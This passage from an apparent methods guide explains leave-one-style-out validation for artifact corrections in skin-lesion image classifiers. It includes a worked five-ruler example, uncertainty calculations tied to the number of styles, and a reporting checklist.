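The best evidence for this approach comes from outside image correction. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, studied 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. They set aside one source as the final test and used the other four to estimate how well a model would do on it. They made one estimate with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the four sources and splits the recordings at random, and another by leaving out one of the four at a time.

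For a residual network, ordinary cross-validation overestimated the area under the ROC curve by an average of 0.112, while leaving out whole sources underestimated it by only 0.006. The advantage was much smaller for a transformer, where ordinary cross-validation overestimated the area by an average of 0.040 and leaving out whole sources underestimated it by 0.030. For both networks, leaving out whole sources also made the error vary more from one final test source to another.

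The estimate can be slightly pessimistic, because each round builds on one source fewer than the final model will. In the linear model, for example, if the style part has a squared length of 1 and there are many rulers of each style, a correction built on K styles leaves 1/(K + 1) of the effect for a new style. A correction built on four styles therefore leaves 20%, while the final one, built on all five, leaves 17%. Leinonen and colleagues point out that more folds can't easily fix this, because each new fold would require a new source.

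The researcher should tune the penalty strength separately within each of the five rounds, by leaving out each of the four remaining styles in turn, choosing the strength that works best on them, and refitting with all four. Choosing the strength with the best average over the five rounds would let every style influence the choice. With ten candidate strengths, the separate tuning takes 105 fits, ten for each of the ten ways to choose three styles out of five, plus one final fit per round. That is practical for a projection but may take too much compute for fine-tuning. Fixing the strength in advance would take less.

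Leinonen and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the source of each recording, to check that the sources differed. A similar classifier could test the style labels. If it can't tell two groups of cut-outs apart, leaving one group out probably tests little new. Even groups it can tell apart may be the same make under different lighting.

### Why variants add less than new sources

Rotating one ruler 50 times produces 50 different sets of pixels, but the typeface, material and spacing of the marks stay the same. Suppose that, in the linear model, a ruler's shift has three parts, each with squared length 1: the shared part c, a style part and a part that changes with each variant. Averaging 50 variants nearly removes the last part but leaves the style part intact. The mean shift has squared length 1 + 1 + 1/50 = 2.02, so the correction leaves a new style with 1 − 1/2.02, or about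 50%, of its effect. In this example, five styles with one variant each work better. The squared length is then 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, and a new style keeps 29% of its effect.

Variants do help when they change what differs between real styles. Suppose half of the style part's squared length comes from colour and half from shape. If the researcher recolours the ruler so widely that the colour part averages out, the mean shift has squared length 1.5, and a new style keeps 33%. Adding a second style would give the same result, but further recolouring can't lower the 33% because every copy has the same shape.

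An image generator could also change the ruler's shape, but its rulers might still share traces of the generator, and their designs might not match any ruler in use. Variants help a test average over positions and angles, but 50 variants of one ruler still count as one style.

### A worked example with five rulers

In this invented example, a researcher has five makes of ruler, A to E. In each round, the researcher builds the correction on four makes, then tests it on the fifth and on new rulers of the other four. For the tests, the researcher pastes every ruler into the same clean photographs, so differences between lesions can't explain differences in results between rulers.

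The *effect left* is the accuracy loss from pasting after the correction, divided by the loss before it. Pasting in ruler A lowered the uncorrected network's accuracy by 40 points. After a correction built on the other four rulers, pasting in ruler A lowered accuracy by 8 points, so 20% of the effect was left. The "seen" column averages the four rounds in which that make was among those used to build the correction.

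| Ruler | Loss before correction (points) | Loss after, unseen (points) | Effect left, unseen | Effect left, seen | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 20% | 4% | 16 |
| B | 50 | 11 | 22% | 6% | 16 |
| C | 25 | 7 | 28% | 5% | 23 |
| D | 50 | 18 | 36% | 7% | 29 |
| E | 25 | 11 | 44% | 8% | 36 |
| Mean | 38 | 11 | 30% | 6% | 24 |

A researcher who tested only familiar makes would report that 6% of the effect remained. For an unfamiliar make, the best estimate is 30%, so testing only familiar makes overstates the correction's performance by an estimated 24 points. The paper should include all three figures and the individual results, because a clinic that uses ruler E would still have 44% of the effect.

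### Uncertainty depends on the number of styles

The five unseen results have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the standard error of their mean is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. Because five results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The effect left on unseen makes is therefore 30% ± 12 points, or roughly 18% to 42%. The same calculation gives 24 ± 11 points for the difference between seen and unseen makes.

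More photographs would hardly narrow these intervals. Suppose the true results differ between makes with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the limited number of photographs adds an independent error of 2 points to each make's result. The standard error is √((10² + 2²)/5), or 4.6 points. With a million photographs, it would still be 4.5. Only more styles can reduce it much:

| Styles tested | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
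|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | ±90 |
| 3 | 5.8 | ±25 |
| 5 | 4.5 | ±12 |
| 10 | 3.2 | ±7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | ±5 |

With two styles, the interval is so wide that the average provides almost no information about other styles, so the researcher should report the two results separately and limit the claim to those styles.

A standard deviation of 10 points may also be too low. When Winkler and colleagues tested scale bars on an uncorrected network, the effect varied far more than that from one scale bar to another. The variation after a correction depends on the correction, so researchers have to measure it in each study.

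The intervals are also approximate because any two rounds of the rotation share three of their four building styles, so their results aren't fully independent. Leinonen and colleagues note that this kind of dependence makes it difficult to calculate confidence intervals from cross-validation. The calculation also treats the five makes as a random sample of the rulers in use. If all five came from one hospital, we could infer little about rulers elsewhere, even from a narrow interval.

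### Reporting checklist

The procedure as a whole is this reference's inference, but several steps have precedents in published work.

| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| The claim, and the artifact styles it covers | Inference from Kapoor and Narayanan's exception for dependent data |
| The number of photographs, patients, lesions and styles at each stage | Rotemberg and colleagues provide patient and lesion identifiers; counting styles is an inference |
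| How the researcher looked for duplicates, and how many they removed | Published practice, as in the work of Cassidy and colleagues and Dzieniszewska and colleagues; searching the cut-outs is an inference |
| Which styles served for building, tuning and testing | Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues separate training and test exemplars; rotating styles is an inference from how Leinonen and colleagues rotate sources |
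| How the researcher found and cut out the test artifacts | Avoiding the correction's CAV is an inference |
| Which exemplars supplied the direction for any TCAV score | *Navigating Neural Space* takes its directions from test images; using unseen styles is an inference |
| Each style's effect before and after the correction | Winkler and colleagues report effects by style for an uncorrected network; doing so after a correction is an inference |
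| The effect left on seen and unseen styles, the difference, and intervals based on the number of styles | Inference from standard statistics |
| The size of each natural group, and the results for it | Plumb and colleagues compare natural groups |
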